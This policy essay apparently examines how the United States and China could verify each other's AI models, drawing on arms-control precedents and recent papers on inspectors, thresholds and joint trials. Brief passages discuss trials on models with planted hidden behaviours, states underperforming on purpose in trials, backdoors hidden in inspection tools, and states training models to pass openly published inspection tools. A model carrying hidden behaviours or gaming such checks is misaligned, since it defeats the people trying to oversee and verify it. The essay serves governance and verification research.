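For thirteen years under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses about 100 international civil servants in The Hague as inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared such arrangements across 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time.

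A government is more likely to believe its own inspectors, but the other side can dismiss their findings as partisan. That mattered less at Votkinsk, where inspectors checked the size and type of missiles. A finding about a feature in a model depends mostly on how the inspectors interpret it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This seems a stronger reason to use an international body for AI than it was for missiles.

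An international body would still pass the hardest decisions to governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report facts after a challenge inspection, and a council of 41 member states considers whether they amount to a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency divides these roles similarly. In November 2003 it reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for years, but said it had so far found no evidence linking that work to weapons. American officials disputed the second finding. The agency's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, by 22 votes to one, with twelve members, including Russia and China, abstaining.

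Staffing would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical challenge inspections exclude inspectors from both the accused and the accusing state. Applying that rule to AI would also exclude a large share of the world's interpretability researchers. China might not accept British experts as neutral, given how closely Britain works with American developers.

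Some states might prefer never to accuse anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that challenge inspections, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested, go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose automatic triggers, such as an unexplained change in a data centre's computing, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would work for electricity use but badly for a feature inside a model, because somebody has to label the feature before it can trigger anything.

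Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation for a treaty with many members. Two rivals would more likely send their own inspectors, as almost all bilateral treaties have, and might add a small panel for disputes. Each side could choose one expert, and those two could choose a third. The panel's opinion wouldn't be binding, but a government that had helped choose the panel would at least find it awkward to reject.

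### What the rivals could agree beforehand

The two sides should first agree on a threshold, preferably one that doesn't depend on how a feature is labeled. The treaty could count how many of the model's answers change when inspectors suppress a feature, and require a much larger effect than they get from suppressing random features of similar strength. It could also set how many autoencoders each side may train. Each autoencoder finds partly different features, so the more inspectors train, the more likely they are to find something alarming by chance.

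Hu and colleagues offer a useful rule for the disputed feature, which is to state what a component is supposed to do and derive predictions from that. The Americans might predict that suppressing the feature will make the model's policy advice friendlier to Washington and leave its news summaries unchanged. The Chinese might predict that the summaries will get worse, because the model needs the feature to follow disputes between states. Both sides would write down their predictions before the test. The result could still be mixed, but it would be harder for either side to fit a story to it afterwards.

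The parties would also need a procedure for cases that stay unclear. The INF Treaty set up a Special Verification Commission where the two sides could discuss compliance questions. An AI treaty might give the inspected state 30 days to explain a finding, then allow a limited set of further tests, then refer the case to the panel. It should also specify what happens if the panel can't decide. The inspected state would find more frequent inspections of that model easier to accept than a declaration of breach.

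Thresholds mean little unless both sides know how well the methods work. A neutral party could build several dozen models from one open model and plant hidden behaviours in some of them, without revealing which. American and Chinese teams would then examine all of them separately. The results would show how often each team was right, how often it wrongly flagged a clean model, and how often the two teams agreed.

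Agreement needs a measure that allows for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the teams agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose both teams classify the same 100 features as suspicious or harmless, each finds 30 suspicious, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Although the teams agree on 80% of all the features, they agree on only 20 of the 40 that either team found suspicious.

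In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union compared two ways of measuring the yield of a nuclear explosion. American officials wanted to measure Soviet explosions with a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable at a rate that depends on the yield. Soviet officials preferred seismometers. The two sides tried both methods on one explosion in Nevada that August and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. In 1990 they agreed a protocol that used both. A trial on AI models with planted behaviours would likewise give inspectors a known answer to measure against, though only for those behaviours.

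From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts brought seismologists from rival blocs together in Geneva to design a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, and it ran several large trials. Its mandate left governments, not the group, to judge whether such a network would be adequate to verify a ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of the group's ideas. Three years later the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty, and doubts about verification were among the main objections.

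As Daley says, twenty years is too long for AI. He suggests short rounds of joint testing that begin before governments fix their positions. The testers should use threats that both sides have agreed on in advance, disclose who paid for the tests, and report margins of error. For sensitive work, a panel that both sides trust could publish the conclusions and keep the methods secret.

A state might also cheat in the trials, either by holding back its best tools so that the other side underestimates them or by doing badly on purpose so that it can later call the method unreliable. The states would also have to negotiate who the neutral party should be. Even friendly partners find such trials hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to test each other's public models again.

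Joint work of this kind has some support in China. Dong, writing in August 2026, rejects the idea that China and the United States must rebuild trust before they can cooperate. She wants scientists from both countries, Europe and Singapore to work out together which abilities to test and what evidence to require. In her view, verification has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. But she says that from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests. She also expects continued disagreement over where to draw red lines and where test data comes from. Both issues would affect how a team labelled the disputed feature.

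Shih and colleagues, whose paper the Safe AI Forum published in November, also call for research on verification that both countries can trust. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. A dispute over what a feature means would presumably fall under oversight, since nobody can yet write a proof that would settle it. Shih and colleagues add that practical arrangements will need to involve public authorities and companies. Asia Society's account suggests that neither government has an office ready to take that on.

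### The risk in sharing tools

Joint trials work best if both teams have tools of similar quality. If the American autoencoder is much better than the Chinese one, Chinese officials can't check the American finding and have little reason to accept it. Sharing the better tool would solve that, but it might also help China's developers improve their models.

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. They don't assess interpretability separately, but their risks apply to it fairly directly:

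| Risk | How it could arise with inspection tools | A way to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI everywhere | Developers use the tools to find and fix weaknesses in their models | Share methods that are already public |
| Helping the rival more than oneself | The side with worse tools catches up | Fix the version and settings of the shared tool |
| Exposing other secrets | Tests for weapons knowledge reveal what a state's own experts know | Run trials on harmless subjects |
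| Giving the rival a chance to do harm | One side hides a flaw in the tool that makes its own models look clean | Publish the code and pay people who find flaws |

The second risk is real for methods that bring out a model's hidden abilities. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which helps evaluators find the limit of what a model can do. It also makes the model better at many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. Recipes for retraining a model to recover concealed knowledge might help developers in the same way.

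The last risk, which arises only in joint development, is a hidden flaw in the inspection tool. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor", and think one would be more likely to be found if the tool were developed openly, with large rewards for finding flaws. But openness also lets a state study the tool and train its next model to pass it. This is less of a problem with warheads, because knowing how a neutron detector works doesn't let a state change how many neutrons plutonium gives off.

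Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and shared protocols to be among the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. They are more cautious about joint evaluations, because evaluation uncovers things that were not known before. Verification, as they define it, mostly confirms or refutes a claim someone has already made, such as that a model was trained on a particular dataset, so it need not teach the rival anything new. Checking a model's fingerprint is verification in this sense, and so is a fixed test of weapons knowledge. An open search of a model's internals for hidden objectives is much closer to evaluation, so their favourable judgement doesn't really extend to it.

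In two older cases, rivals shared just enough to cooperate. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed state could inspect the aircraft first. For AI, the equivalent would be a published autoencoder or probe with agreed settings, which the inspected state could examine before anyone used it.

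Public tools and open models would be enough to start. Chinese and American researchers could each study the same release of Qwen or Llama, compare their labels, and find out how often they disagree before a secret model is involved. No government would have to reveal anything. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists already write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and some of these papers are on AI safety.

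Governments could also choose to do less. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries don't inspect each other's models. That is closer to current policy. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September have no means of verification or enforcement. If American officials used that channel to ask about a suspicious feature in an open Chinese model, Beijing could answer or ignore them, and nobody would have the job of deciding whether an answer was good enough.
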